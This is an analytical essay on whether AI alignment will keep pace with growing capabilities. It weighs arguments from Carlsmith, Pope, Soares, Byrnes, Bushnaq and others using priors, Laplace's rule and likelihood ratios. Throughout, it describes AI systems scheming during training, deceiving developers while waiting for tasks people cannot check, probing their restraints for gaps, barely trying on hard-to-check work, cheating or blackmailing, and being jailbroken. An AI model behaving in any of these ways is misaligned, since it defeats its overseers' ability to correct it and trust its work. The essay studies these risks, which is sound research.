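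They are criticizing an argument about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different goal later. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works on the values of Anthropic's Claude models, had written that a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well in training, while a schemer could have almost any goal, since almost any goal would give it a reason to behave well. By that count, there are "more" schemers. The addition example shows that such a count can mislead, but the cases differ because a network that had memorized its examples would fail on the first new problem, while a successful schemer would keep giving right answers until it no longer needed to.

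Carlsmith puts more trust in a looser version. He thinks the possibility of a schemer should get "substantive weight" because there seem to be many ways for training to produce one, unless someone has a further story about why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope answer that people once had the same vague feeling about memorization and were wrong. Carlsmith welcomed the criticism and said he expects the best evidence to come from experiments anyway. His looser version seems enough to make scheming worth investigating, but not enough to determine whether its probability is 5% or 95%.

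### Takeover as the specific event

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made the opposite case in 2023. He thought the world would have a real chance of avoiding AI takeover even if the groups working on the problem stayed about as small and uninfluential as they were and produced no surprising insights. He called "luck could be enough" the strong default on priors, said the burden was on the other side, and added that he had heard no knockdown arguments for doom.

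Karnofsky's claim is weaker than it may sound. In the same essay he calls danger "likely by default" though not assured, and says he doesn't want anyone to relax. He is arguing with people who think success by luck has almost no chance, so he only needs to show that it is plausible. He offers some support by sketching how things might go well, though he admits many readers will find the sketch vague and wishful. Someone who quoted his claim as a reason to expect safety would be claiming much more than he did.

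One commenter accepted where Karnofsky placed the burden of proof but doubted that the default was strong. The commenter wrote that people who introduce revolutionary technologies have rarely shown much foresight, citing social media and the food industry's part in obesity. Karnofsky had described a good future as one where no catastrophe happens, which makes it sound like the normal course of events. The commenter described it as one where humanity solves enormous coordination problems and puts compassionate people in control of a godlike technology. Under that description, the good future is the outcome that needs explaining. But the commenter didn't press this point, and added that priors are much less useful than arguments about how hard alignment is and how fast AI will improve.

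Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human ratings, has a more numerical reason for a low prior. As Rohin Shah summarizes it, few things can reduce the expected value of the future by 10%, because if there were many, no value would be left. The prior that any particular thing does so should therefore be low. If each of several independent threats removes a tenth of whatever value remains, six of them leave 53% and seven leave 48%. Anyone who thinks the future will keep at least half of its value can therefore believe in at most six such threats.

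Commenters on Shah's summary were not convinced. One imagined ten "death stars" on their way to Earth, each of which would destroy 90% of the remaining value. The expected value would fall from 100 to 10, then 1, then 0.1, without ever reaching zero, so a world could contain many terrible threats and still have something to lose. Another pointed out that several dangers might each be enough to ruin the future, in which case removing only one would gain nothing, but removing all of them would gain a great deal.

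Even if at most six things can each reduce the expected value of the future by a tenth, the prior for AI depends on how many candidates there are. If the candidates are a thousand new technologies, each gets a prior of 0.6%. But AI may be the only technology that might surpass people at everything, and if that is how candidates are chosen, the limit of six hardly constrains its prior. Christiano also considered the arguments for doom and the ways they might fail: there might be no problem, a little effort might solve it, or people might agree not to build the dangerous systems. He then estimated that AI reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%, and thought that concerted work could halve that loss.

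Any one of those ways out would prevent disaster, so disaster requires all of them to fail. *What are the odds?* (2025) examines a more formal model of the same kind, with four layers of safety. Technical obstacles might stop AI from becoming powerful enough, society might stop its development, powerful AIs might be aligned, or people might oversee the ones that aren't. Doom requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, the probability of doom is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%.

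However, each of those numbers has to be the chance that a layer fails given that the earlier ones already have. If the first layer has a 50% chance of failing, and each later layer has a 90% chance of failing once the earlier ones have, the chance of doom is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 36%. A pessimist can also apply the same kind of calculation to survival. If people have to align the first powerful system, keep careless rivals from building another, keep criminals from using either, and align every successor, and each has a 50% chance of success, the chance of survival is 6%. The result depends on whether one success is enough to save the world or one failure is enough to ruin it, and nobody can settle that by counting the steps.

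Soares predicts a sudden burst of generality and, at the same time, the failure of all alignment techniques. Pope asks him why anyone should consider such a specific combination of events without the evolutionary analogy.

Pope attributes the burst in human capabilities to culture. Other animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly all of that learning dies with them. By his estimate, a human brain updates itself about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one small change. Once people could pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they had learned, culture advanced about 100,000 times faster than biology. AI developers already keep most of what their systems learn, so AI has no similar gain to make by starting to pass it on. Pope compares evolution to a carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, a mistake from which other carmakers have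 little to learn.

If the burst and the failure were independent, they would be unlikely to occur together. Suppose the burst has a 30% chance and alignment has a 10% chance of failing whether or not the burst happens. The chance of both is 0.3 × 0.1, or 3%. But Soares thinks the burst would cause the failure, because a system that reasons better finds more grounds for evading its shutdown training. If the failure has an 80% chance given the burst, the chance of both is 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%. To answer Pope's question, Soares therefore has to support the link between the two, and he can't do that by pointing to humans if Pope is right about culture.

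Pope's objection is also weaker against the general claim that alignment will fail. Alignment could fail without a sudden burst, and a disaster doesn't require every technique to fail at once. Pope says that AI progress could become very fast, for instance if AIs did much of the research, though he expects present alignment techniques to mostly keep working if it does.

### One list, opposite priors

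Suppose developers want to know whether a new AI will accept shutdown in a situation its training never covered. They think of eight possibilities. It might accept because it wants what its operators want, because it cares only about its current task, because it follows the rule out of habit, or because it doesn't notice that it could resist. It might resist to gain money, knowledge or praise, or to survive. They have no other information, so they give every group of possibilities the same probability.

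| How they group the eight possibilities | Number of groups | Chance that the AI accepts shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance as one group, each motive for resisting separately | 5 | 20% |
| Each reason for accepting separately, resistance as one group | 5 | 80% |
| All eight separately | 8 | 50% |

Every row covers the same possibilities. Pessimists tend to use the first grouping, which has one safe goal and many dangerous ones, while optimists tend to use the second, which has one disaster and many ways to avoid it. The third row looks fairer, but it no longer does if someone splits the desire for money into a desire for dollars and a desire for euros.

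Philosophers call the rule behind all three rows the principle of indifference, which gives each outcome the same probability when there is no reason to favour any. Its problems are much older than AI, and *Counting arguments in AI safety* illustrates one with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and someone draws a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if they pick its endpoints at random, 1/2 if they pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if they pick its midpoint at random inside the circle. The question has no answer until someone says how they choose the chord, just as a question about a "random" superintelligence has no answer until someone says how people train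 it.

The philosopher Michael Huemer suggests rescuing the principle by applying it only to whatever explains everything else. Someone who thinks that an AI stores its goal separately, and that this goal drives all its behaviour, could then reasonably count goals. Belrose and Pope instead think that training produces a collection of habits suited to different situations, and that people describe some of those habits as a goal afterwards. If they are right, the behaviour explains the goals, and there is no reason to count goals first. This disagreement is about how AI systems work inside, so experiments could help resolve it, but further counting can't.

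A commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* still thought the pessimists had the stronger case, because nearly every sensible way of dividing the possibilities leaves friendly goals with a tiny share. Its author replied that only a vanishing fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal smarter than a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs regularly. Nobody knows how hard it would be to make "don't kill us" as regular a result of training. The commenter's own estimates, admittedly off the cuff, also kept almost none of the original prior once training was taken into account. The commenter gave a random superintelligent network an absurdly small chance of being friendly, but put the chance at about 20% for one that had first learned from human text and perhaps 50% after further training.

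The author also refused to replace the pessimistic prior with an even one, preferring to assign no definite number. The commenter thought this made no sense and argued that anyone would reveal a probability by accepting an imaginary bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligence spares everyone and costs one cent if it doesn't. Accepting would reveal very little, because the bet is worth taking on average for anyone who puts the chance of survival above one in 100 billion. An agnostic can accept it and still decline every bet near even odds, which is roughly what the author said they would do.

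### What a confident estimate owes

If neither side can assume a favourable prior, each must argue for whatever probability it ends up with, and the more confident it is, the stronger that argument must be. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one claim is true than if its rival is. The table shows how strong the combined evidence must be to move someone from a starting estimate of the chance of failure to a final one.

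| Starting chance that alignment fails | To reach 1% | To reach 50% | To reach 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 to 1 for persistence | 9 to 1 for failure | 441 to 1 for failure |
| 50% | 99 to 1 for persistence | none | 49 to 1 for failure |
| 90% | 891 to 1 for persistence | 9 to 1 for persistence | about 5 to 1 for failure |

For comparison, the better of the two drug tests in the earlier example gives a likelihood ratio of 9.5 to 1 when it finds nothing wrong. Someone who starts with a 50% risk would need slightly more than two independent tests of that quality to bring it down to 1%. Starting at 1% would avoid the need for tests, but the prior would then need all the justification that the tests would have provided.

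Belrose and Pope received a demand of this kind after their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control* put the risk of an AI takeover at about 1%. They argued that each generation of controllable AIs can help control the next, so the process could continue indefinitely, even to very high levels of capability. One critic agreed that this would work if each generation could thoroughly align the next. But developers might manage only something weaker, such as monitoring a new system closely enough to get useful work from it without a disaster. In that case, every handover would look like a success at first, even though all the AIs smarter than humans might be deceiving their developers and waiting for tasks that people can't check.

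Another critic saw reasonable hope for this plan, but thought that a risk below 1% "doesn't seem right" without a concrete proposal and an argument that it would work. The critic asked Belrose and Pope for something better than a feeling that gradual improvement ought to succeed. This demand is fair and limited, since they would only have to support the number they gave, not prove that alignment will hold. One participant in the same exchange put the risk from AIs of roughly human ability at around 15%, and someone with an estimate like that would have much less to justify.

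A 1% estimate requires every handover in a chain to be very reliable. If there are 20 handovers and each has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 18%. To keep the total at 1%, each could have only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of failing. Belrose, speaking for herself, answered a different criticism, that their arguments apply only to systems like today's language models. She denied this and said the arguments hold whenever developers can adjust a network's internal connections directly. That would extend the argument to more kinds of AI, but it doesn't make any handover more reliable.

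Confident pessimists, such as Bensinger and colleagues, have just as much to prove. According to *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, Kokotajlo now expects the default path to end in AI takeover and extinction, and gives humanity roughly a 25–30% chance of reaching the better future he hopes for. That forecast is gloomy but not extreme, and it would take far weaker evidence to support it than to support Yudkowsky's near-certainty.

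One of the most pessimistic critics of *AI is easy to control* explicitly accepted that pessimists must justify their prediction. This critic campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI and puts the chance of doom above 98% if developers build human-level AI before 2040. A commenter argued that danger should be the default assumption and that those who say alignment is possible bear the burden of proof. The critic disagreed, arguing that no earlier technology has wiped out humanity, so the claim that superintelligence probably will is extraordinary and needs good reasons, which the critic believed they had. They also thought that relying on the burden of proof would do harm. Policymakers will ask Meta whether its AI is dangerous, and if campaigners have told them only that the burden of proof is on Meta, they won't be able to judge its answer.

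## What does the record of machine learning suggest?

People who distrust counting arguments can look at experience instead. Developers have carried methods over from one generation of AI models to the next many times, and how often those methods kept working could serve as a prior for whether alignment methods will too. The record is encouraging for ordinary upgrades, but much less so for how models hold up against deliberate attempts to make them fail.

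### Pope's 88 pairs

Pope sets out the encouraging part most fully. Having rejected evolution as a guide to AI, he thinks forecasters should rely mostly on evidence from AI development itself. He claims that alignment techniques already keep working when human researchers make models more capable, and he expects the same when AIs do the research. To support this, he drew up two lists in April 2023. One contains eight alignment techniques:

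- reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model toward answers that human raters prefer
- constitutional AI, in which a model rewrites its own answers to fit written principles and then trains on the results
- instruction prompt tuning, which leaves the model unchanged and learns a prompt that makes it follow instructions better
- having a language model write the tests that developers use to find out how models behave
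- pretraining with human preferences, which brings people's preferences into the first and longest phase of training
- searching a model's internal activity for signs of what it takes to be true
- process-based supervision, which judges a model's steps as well as its final answer
- having a model write the examples from which it learns to follow instructions

The other list contains eleven recent advances in capabilities. Two make better use of computing power. The Chinchilla scaling laws give the best balance between a model's size and the amount of text it trains on, and another method improves a trained model with 0.1% more computing. Three let developers train or run models with less memory or less traffic between chips. Another four are better tuning of the training settings, a possible improvement on the usual training algorithm (Adam), repeated training on high-quality text, and an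 extra step that keeps training stable. The last two change a model's design. RETRO lets a model look up passages in a database, and Hyena replaces attention, the mechanism that language models normally use to relate the words in a text to each other.

Pope pairs eight alignment techniques with eleven capabilities advances and doesn't expect catastrophic interference in any of the 88 pairs. For example, if a team developed its human-feedback training on models that followed older scaling laws, he expects it to transfer pretty well to models that follow the Chinchilla laws. Switching to RETRO would probably upset the settings a team had found for human-feedback training and give anyone analysing the model another part to track, but he thinks ordinary engineering can fix such problems. The people behind the eleven advances weren't trying to stay compatible with alignment methods, so he thinks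 developers who did try should have even less trouble.

Pope makes one major exception, for techniques that depend on the details of a model's internal structure. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside a model, needed different tools for older image-recognition networks than for today's language models. This is partly why Pope is more sceptical of interpretability as an alignment method. The exception may also cover one of his own eight techniques, looking for what a model represents as true, because it too requires reading the model's internal activity.

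These are all predictions. Pope reports no experiment on any of the 88 pairs, and he writes that measuring the interference seems "very very important". He proposes picking a technique and an advance at random, applying both, and checking whether the advance makes the technique less effective. Researchers have since run roughly similar tests. In 2026, for instance, Anthropic found that a method for reducing alignment failures stayed effective on a model 4.5 times larger. But one such result is not enough to confirm the predictions in Pope's table.

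### One in 90, or one in 13

Suppose, generously, that all 88 predictions came true. How likely is it that the next case will fail? The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out an answer for any unbroken run of successes. His rule assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance s of succeeding, and that before the first trial every value of s from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chance of n successes in a row is then the average of sⁿ over all those values, which is 1/(n + 1). The chance of n + m in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that a run of n successes will continue for m more:

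P(next m all succeed | n successes) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

The chance that the next trial fails is therefore 1/(n + 2). After 88 successes, that is 1/90, or about 1.1%, which seems very safe.

But the 88 pairs are not independent, because each advance appears in eight of them, and an advance that spoiled one technique would probably spoil others that work in a similar way. Three or four of Pope's techniques, for example, rely on a model learning from text that expresses somebody's preferences. If each advance counts as one trial, there have been only eleven trials, and the chance that the next advance breaks at least one technique is 1/13, or 7.7%. The chance that at least one of the next eleven advances does so is 11/23, or about 48%.

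The same record has now produced risks of about 1% and about 48%, mostly because the two figures are for different events. The chance that one technique fails with one advance is 1/90, but a new advance has to work with all eight techniques, so 1/90 understates the chance that the next advance will break alignment. Counting in pairs, the chance of at least one failure among the next eight is 8/97, or 8.2%, close to the 7.7% that comes from counting in advances. For the next 88 pairs it is 88/177, or just under 50%, again close to the 48%.

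The choice of unit weakens the evidence more when the units are larger. Pope's eleven advances all come from one period, when developers built language models in broadly the same way. If a failure would come from abandoning that approach, the whole period counts as a single trial, and if it would come from a sharp left turn, there have been no trials.

| What counts as one trial | Trials so far, all assumed successful | Chance that the next one fails |
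|---|---|---|
| One technique with one advance | 88 | 1/90 |
| One advance with all eight techniques | 11 | 1/13 |
| One period of building models in the same way | 1 | 1/3 |
| One sharp left turn | 0 | 1/2 |

The 1/2 in the last row is just Laplace's starting assumption and contains no information from machine learning. To choose a row, someone has to say what would cause alignment to fail, and they can't learn that from the record.

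None of these figures is the probability of a disaster. If a new design made human-feedback training useless, developers might notice within a day, and could return to the old design or rely on another technique. Someone could therefore accept a 48% chance of at least one such episode in eleven advances and still be very optimistic about the outcome, but would find it harder to argue that alignment will keep pace without deliberate effort.

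### Small steps

One of Pope's commenters thought his list was reassuring only because everything on it was modest. The alignment techniques nudge a system that is already fairly close to what developers want, and the capability advances change it only a little. The commenter thought harder problems, such as a system that resists having its goals changed, would call for stronger techniques rather than just more careful use of existing ones, and expected the stronger techniques to break more easily when the system changed.

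Pope's own views give another reason to discount the list. He thinks a model gets its values much more from its training data than from its design or training settings. He says replacing one training algorithm with another would barely affect how nice a language model is. But most of his eleven advances are changes of that kind. Only one, training on good text more than once, concerns the data, and it adds no new text. So even someone who expects alignment to fail could have predicted that these advances would do little harm.

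Pope considers changes to the data riskier. An AI that keeps refining its own training data could enter strange feedback loops that lead it away from human values. He still thinks people can manage this, because training a model to do something in one situation mainly makes it more likely to do similar things in similar situations. He also argues that developers already train on an enormous variety of internet text, and that alignment wouldn't work now if any given part of that text were likely to wreck it. The same commenter pointed to trojans, hidden triggers that someone can plant in a model with a small amount of training data, and to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Pope concedes that longer-term effects are harder to predict, especially when developers train new models on the output of old ones.

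Developers have since moved in the direction that worried him more. Byrnes describes how they began training models on problems with known answers and rewarding the attempts that succeed. This changes what a model is rewarded for, so it tests alignment techniques in a way that a more efficient number format does not. A list of advances made today would be a better test than Pope's, whatever the results.

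### A good record below a threshold

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, raised a more basic objection. He agreed that the survival of alignment techniques was some evidence for Pope, since it would have counted against Pope if they had kept breaking whenever developers changed a training method. But he argued that the models in question all had similar capabilities, and that people who expect alignment to fail expect it for reasons that apply only to much more capable models. The techniques' survival so far therefore does little to test those reasons.

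How much a clean record proves depends on the kind of failure being considered. Suppose that if alignment is going to last, there was a 99% chance of getting through the eleven advances without serious trouble. If alignment instead wears away gradually, and each advance had a 10% chance of causing a visible breakdown, the chance of a clean record was 0.9^11, or 31%. The record then favours persistence by about 3 to 1, and someone who had considered gradual failure and persistence equally likely should now put gradual failure at 24%. But suppose failure occurs only above some threshold that no system has reached, and the chance of a clean record was 95%. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.04 to 1, and someone who had put this kind of failure at 50% should now put it at 49%.

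Mowshowitz is right, then, that Pope's record hardly counts against his view. But if no observation so far could have counted against a threshold, none has supported it either, so he needs some other reason to believe in one. Otherwise, anyone could put a threshold just above any good record and refuse, for example, to board an aeroplane slightly larger than those already flown. He also complains that people who plan to study alignment in today's systems and apply the lessons to later ones are assuming what they need to prove. Some of them are, but a pessimist who dismisses every such experiment in advance is also making an assumption.

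Byrnes offers a reason to expect a threshold. He describes a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them any new information, because they came up with ideas, picked out the ones that made sense, and built on those. He uses "sharp left turn" to mean the point at which AI systems can do all of this by themselves, in any field and without limit. He guesses that the turn would take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

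A commenter replied that capabilities seemed to be growing smoothly, and that if each model is only 10% more capable than the one before, techniques that work on one should work on the next. Byrnes answered that the relevant kind of growth happens without outside improvements. People today have about the same brains as people 100,000 years ago, and nobody gave them better training along the way, but they make nuclear weapons where their ancestors made stone tools. Language models, by contrast, had improved because human engineers kept supplying more layers, more data and better training methods. All eleven of Pope's advances are improvements that engineers supplied, so if Byrnes has picked out the right threshold, they came before it and don't show what happens after it.

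In 2025 he judged that publicly available models could not do this to any significant degree, and he concluded that nobody could settle the argument by observing them. AI systems now work far more independently, so his judgement about the models may no longer hold. If it doesn't, his conclusion fails too, because people could then observe how alignment fares in systems that do learn this way. The commenter would be surprised if a turn came with no warning at all, and a transition that takes a couple of years leaves plenty of time for warnings.

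### Is it easier to judge than to do?

A record of past upgrades can't show why alignment should last. Two writers have tried to explain what the record can't, and they reached opposite conclusions. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, began from a guess in a technical paper about reward models. Developers who train a model on human feedback usually build a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would rate an answer. The guess was that the reward model generalizes better than the model it grades. Millidge thought that if this is true in general, Soares has it backwards and alignment should generalize further than capabilities. He gave five reasons.

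1. Reward models are cheap. Developers often make one by adding a small component to a large language model, and it works well without much effort. Language models also seem to judge ethical questions about as well as people do.
2. A system that is unsure whether something is good can assume that it is bad and leave it alone. A system that is unsure how to do something has no such easy way out, because it has to explore in order to learn.
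3. Checking is generally easier than producing. Mathematicians can verify a proof far more easily than they can find one, and most people can tell whether an imagined situation would be good without knowing how to bring it about.
4. Most human problems come from not knowing what we want or from being unable to get it. Very few come from mistaking a bad situation for a good one.
5. Young children know very well what they want, even in situations that are new to them, long before they are any good at getting it.

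He concludes that AI systems will pick up human values from their training text with almost no extra effort, because people love to discuss their values. The reasons are not equally good. The third is the most general, but a proof is easy to check because mathematicians have exact rules for what counts as one. Nobody has such rules for a plan to reorganize an economy, and its effects may not show for years. The second works only if a system notices that it is unsure and its owners let it keep declining to act while a competitor's system goes ahead.

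An example that Byrnes uses for another purpose counts against the fourth reason. He thinks some laboratories study dangerous viruses in ways that carry risks of a leak far greater than any benefit. Governments could stop this work quite easily but often fund it instead, so if Byrnes is right about the risks, the problem is their judgement rather than their ability. The children in the fifth reason know what they themselves want, but alignment requires a system to want what somebody else wants, which young children often don't.

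In *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (August 2026), Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, argues for the opposite conclusion. He says that a model that acts intelligently in training will usually act intelligently elsewhere, and he expects this to become more true over time. He doesn't think the same holds for acting aligned. He doesn't claim his arguments are original, and Byrnes quotes an early version of one from a list that Yudkowsky published in 2022.

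Bushnaq points out that almost any training rewards competence. If developers accidentally train a model on Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather records, it will be worse at weather than they hoped, but it will still have learned something. Even a model that cheats on its tests has to become more capable to cheat well. Alignment training tolerates mistakes less well. If human raters reward agreeable answers over sincere ones, the model learns to be agreeable, and nothing else in its training makes up for the lost sincerity.

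He also thinks training may select against the motives developers want. A model with something like human empathy, given ten million calculus problems, might stop to consider whether solving them was the best way to do good. A model with a stranger goal that never distracted it from calculus would score slightly better, so training would favour it. On this account, the problem starts in training, well before the model faces a new situation. Developers reward the wrong thing because they don't know what an aligned model would do in the training they have set up.

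His other main point is that the world gives a model feedback on mistaken beliefs but not on mistaken goals. Suppose a quirk in the training data has taught a model that answers to problems about logarithms nearly always begin with a 2. Later the model uses a logarithm to simulate a suspension bridge in a storm, and the simulation goes wrong. The model can trace the error, find the bad habit and stop trusting it, without help from its developers. Now suppose that flawed training has taught another model to value both being nice and making people depend on it. If the model notices the second desire, it will use its existing desires to decide whether to keep it. It might drop the desire for dependence, or it might drop niceness, and no failure like the one in the simulation would show it that it had chosen wrongly.

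A model could want to have whatever values its developers intended, and it would then try to correct such flaws. Bushnaq accepts this, but says developers would first have to instil that desire cleanly enough for it to govern the model's decisions. Developers also correct some flaws from outside by reading complaints, running tests and retraining, and a company whose model made its users miserable would presumably hear about it. That correction stops when people can no longer tell good work from bad, which is the situation both sides are arguing about.

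Competence depends on feedback too, more than Bushnaq's examples suggest. According to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), AIs seem barely to try on tasks that are very hard to check, such as conceptual writing. It isn't obvious whether these systems can't do such work well or can but aren't motivated to. If they can't, capabilities also generalize poorly where nobody can grade the results, and their lead over alignment is smaller than Bushnaq thinks. If the systems can but aren't motivated to, his argument looks stronger.

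### Knowing what people want and caring about it

Millidge and Bushnaq disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Most of Millidge's reasons support the claim that a capable AI will understand human values, which Bushnaq can accept. In his view, an AI that wants to pass its developers' tests needs to understand what they want, but it doesn't need to care about it.

Byrnes builds his review around this distinction. He doesn't dispute that a capable AI could understand what people want, but he questions whether it would still want to help them as each discovery it made changed its options.

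Commenters on his review tended to argue for a point he already grants, that an AI will know what people value. One pointed out that current models understand what their users mean very well, even when the users are tired and misspell their requests. The same commenter added that the models were probably trained on millions of personal stories, judges' decisions, and thousands of philosophy books. This makes it more likely that an AI knows what people value, but an optimist needs a further argument to show that it will act on that knowledge. Byrnes considers three such arguments.

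- People might stay involved in every step, so that they can say what they want as each new option appears. Byrnes agrees that this works well now. But he thinks it can't last if AIs are to speed up research tenfold, because they would then have to make discoveries without waiting for people.
- An AI might use its inventiveness only on the task in hand. Asked to design a protein, it would look for unusual ways to design the protein, and would not look for unusual ways to satisfy its own drives. Byrnes finds this neither fine by default nor doomed.
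- Engineers might directly install the motive they want, using interpretability tools to check it and supervision to maintain it. The most he will say for this is that such plans are not completely certain to end in human extinction.

He leans pessimistic overall but admits that he doesn't know. His doubts about the second argument matter most here because the persistence claim depends on that argument. He has no example of an AI losing a good motive as it learned, and the optimists have no example of an AI keeping one through open-ended learning.

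Carlsmith's *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025) gives a reason to think that understanding and motivation might be connected. AI models encounter human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early, in the text they first learn from, before developers start to shape their behaviour. When training later rewards honest answers, it can build on the concept of honesty that the model already has. Carlsmith thinks this makes such concepts more likely to end up structuring the model's motivations, though he agrees that a model could know what honesty is without being motivated by it. Bushnaq would presumably reply that training can also build on the concept of "what the raters will like".

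### Models under attack

Millidge leaves room for one kind of failure, in which a more powerful model trains directly against a reward model and finds its blind spots. Researchers have known about such blind spots since at least 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that they could make an image classifier mislabel a photograph by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. These altered inputs became known as adversarial examples.

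Researchers have found it much easier to invent defences than to invent ones that work. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences newly accepted at a leading machine learning conference. They defeated six completely and one partly. Defences for language models have fared similarly. In October 2025, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attacked twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and related tricks. The team got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the inventors had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. In 2026, Anthropic still listed compliance with jailbreaks among common alignment failures.

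Greater ability doesn't make the problem go away. The Go program KataGo plays far better than any human, but by 2023 researchers had trained an opponent that beat it in more than 97% of their games. The opponent loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by steering the game into unusual positions that KataGo misjudges. This is a failure of capability, and it complicates Bushnaq's picture, because KataGo had corrected its mistakes over an immense number of games and still had this one. Reality can correct a mistaken belief only if the system encounters situations where the mistake matters.

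This history gives initial grounds for pessimism about whether alignment will last. After more than a decade of work, people can still find inputs that make models misbehave, and they usually break new defences. If alignment training is another such defence, its prospects look poor.

Carlsmith reads the history differently. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make, yet people use them successfully, even on pictures unlike those in their training. A program that sorts photographs of cats only has to be right about enough of the photographs people actually give it, not about every possible photograph. He thinks aligning an AI that has somewhat alien motives might be similar. The AI would have to behave safely in the dangerous situations it actually meets, and developers could limit those situations by controlling what it is able to do. Still, he calls it extremely dangerous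 to rely on strange motives to keep an AI that is smarter than people from seizing power.

The two readings differ over whether anyone is looking for the failures. This is important because a failure rate that hardly matters in ordinary use can be disastrous when someone is trying to cause failures. Suppose a model misbehaves on one input in a million. Someone who gives it a thousand ordinary inputs has about a 0.1% chance of seeing it misbehave. But someone who can try a million different inputs has a 63% chance of finding at least one that causes a failure, and an attacker who learns from each attempt needs far fewer.

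A very capable AI might itself look for gaps in its restraints. Carlsmith describes an old worry about an AI that pursues some long-term goal and that developers have trained never to lie. If taking control would help it reach the goal, it may look for a way to take control without lying, and if developers rule that out too, it may look for another. It would be testing its restraints as attackers test a defence, and the gaps it found would be the ones that mattered. He thinks this is most worrying when the AI has a great many routes to power, since developers can't block them all.

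The optimists' argument therefore depends on classing alignment with ordinary upgrades and ordinary use. Alignment belongs in that class if capabilities keep growing in ways that resemble past growth, if people can still notice and repair what breaks, and if the systems aren't searching for ways around their training. Pope's pairs and Carlsmith's cat photographs come from this class. The record in this class is good, although Pope's part of it consists of predictions.

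Pessimists need a different class of cases, defences that have to hold against a determined opponent, where the record is bad. Or they can say that no past case is relevant, because every one comes from below the threshold. They can't comfortably say both, because a pessimist who dismisses the successful upgrades of language models on the grounds that those models were too weak to count should also dismiss the broken image classifiers of 2013, which were weaker still. Carlsmith makes a similar complaint about people who treat each incident of bad behaviour as a sign that alignment is hard, but don't treat the good behaviour in between as a sign that it is easy.

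The attackers in these experiments were people, or programs people had built to attack, so nobody had to explain why they attacked. To use this part of the record, pessimists have to show that training would produce an AI with a reason to attack its own restraints.

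## Does good behaviour in today's models shift the burden?

Researchers can see what training has produced so far by testing the models that companies already use. Most of these models behave well most of the time. Optimists count this in favour of the persistence claim. Pessimists often reply that they expected good behaviour before the sharp left turn, so it isn't evidence either way. Their reply is partly right, and a short calculation shows to what extent.

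### What a good result is worth

Suppose that today's models have a 95% chance of behaving well if alignment will last, and an 80% chance if it will fail later. Someone starts out thinking that the two are equally likely. If the models behave well, the probability that alignment will last becomes

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) = 54%

If they behave badly, it becomes

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.20) = 20%

Good behaviour raises the estimate by 4 points and bad behaviour lowers it by 30. So pessimists aren't necessarily unfair when they give more weight to one alarming incident than to several clean tests, since both sides expected the clean tests.

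But good behaviour has to count for something. Before anyone looks, the chance of good behaviour is 87.5%, halfway between 95% and 80%. The starting estimate is the average of the two possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is:

0.875 × 54.3% + 0.125 × 20% = 50%

This holds for any numbers. If bad behaviour would lower the estimate, good behaviour must raise it, because the average of the two possible new estimates, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the starting estimate. Anyone who counts today's failures as evidence that alignment will fail must therefore count today's successes as some evidence that it will last.

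A pessimist can deny that good behaviour is evidence for optimism only by saying that it is equally likely whether or not alignment will keep pace. If the chance of good behaviour is 95% in both cases, a 50% estimate that alignment will keep pace should stay at 50% whether models behave well or badly. A pessimist who argues this can't then cite models that cheat or blackmail people as evidence for pessimism.

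With the original numbers, one bad result cancels about eight good ones, and 13 good results in a row would raise the estimate to 90%. These figures hold only if the results are independent, which they seldom are. If the first of ten tests on a model misses a hidden flaw, the other nine may well miss it too, because they all examine the product of the same training.

Mowshowitz accepts the principle. In his reply to Pope, he called the success of present techniques "not zero evidence". But he thinks today's alignment is porous and imprecise, which matters little now but would be very frightening in a far more capable system. In the example, he would raise the 80% towards 95%, but not all the way.

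Soares wrote in 2022 that he was not reassured by language models answering moral questions as well as they answer other questions. Chimps follow human cues better than squirrels do, he says, but this hardly shows that chimps with enhanced minds would be more likely than enhanced squirrels to give up their hunger drives once they understood evolution. He expected AIs to score better and better on measures of alignment before the turn, and expected those scores to create a false sense of security. He also admits that most of the advance warning he expects consists of evidence people have already seen, so those who doubt him now will probably go on doubting until it is too late.

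Soares predicted that models would score well, so he need not change his view when they do. Good answers to moral questions mainly show that a model knows what people value, as Millidge said it would. But the less Soares learns from good scores, the less he can claim to learn from ordinary bad ones.

Soares says that a technical understanding of intelligence could undermine his model, and so could seeing AI pass certain thresholds of capability without a sharp left turn. A full superintelligence that never took the turn would convince him completely, but too late to be useful. The weakest part of his answer is that he doesn't name the thresholds and only hopes to know them when he sees them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's new model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalized the proof of Fermat's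 Last Theorem in 30 hours. Nobody could tell from Soares's post whether that crosses one of his thresholds.

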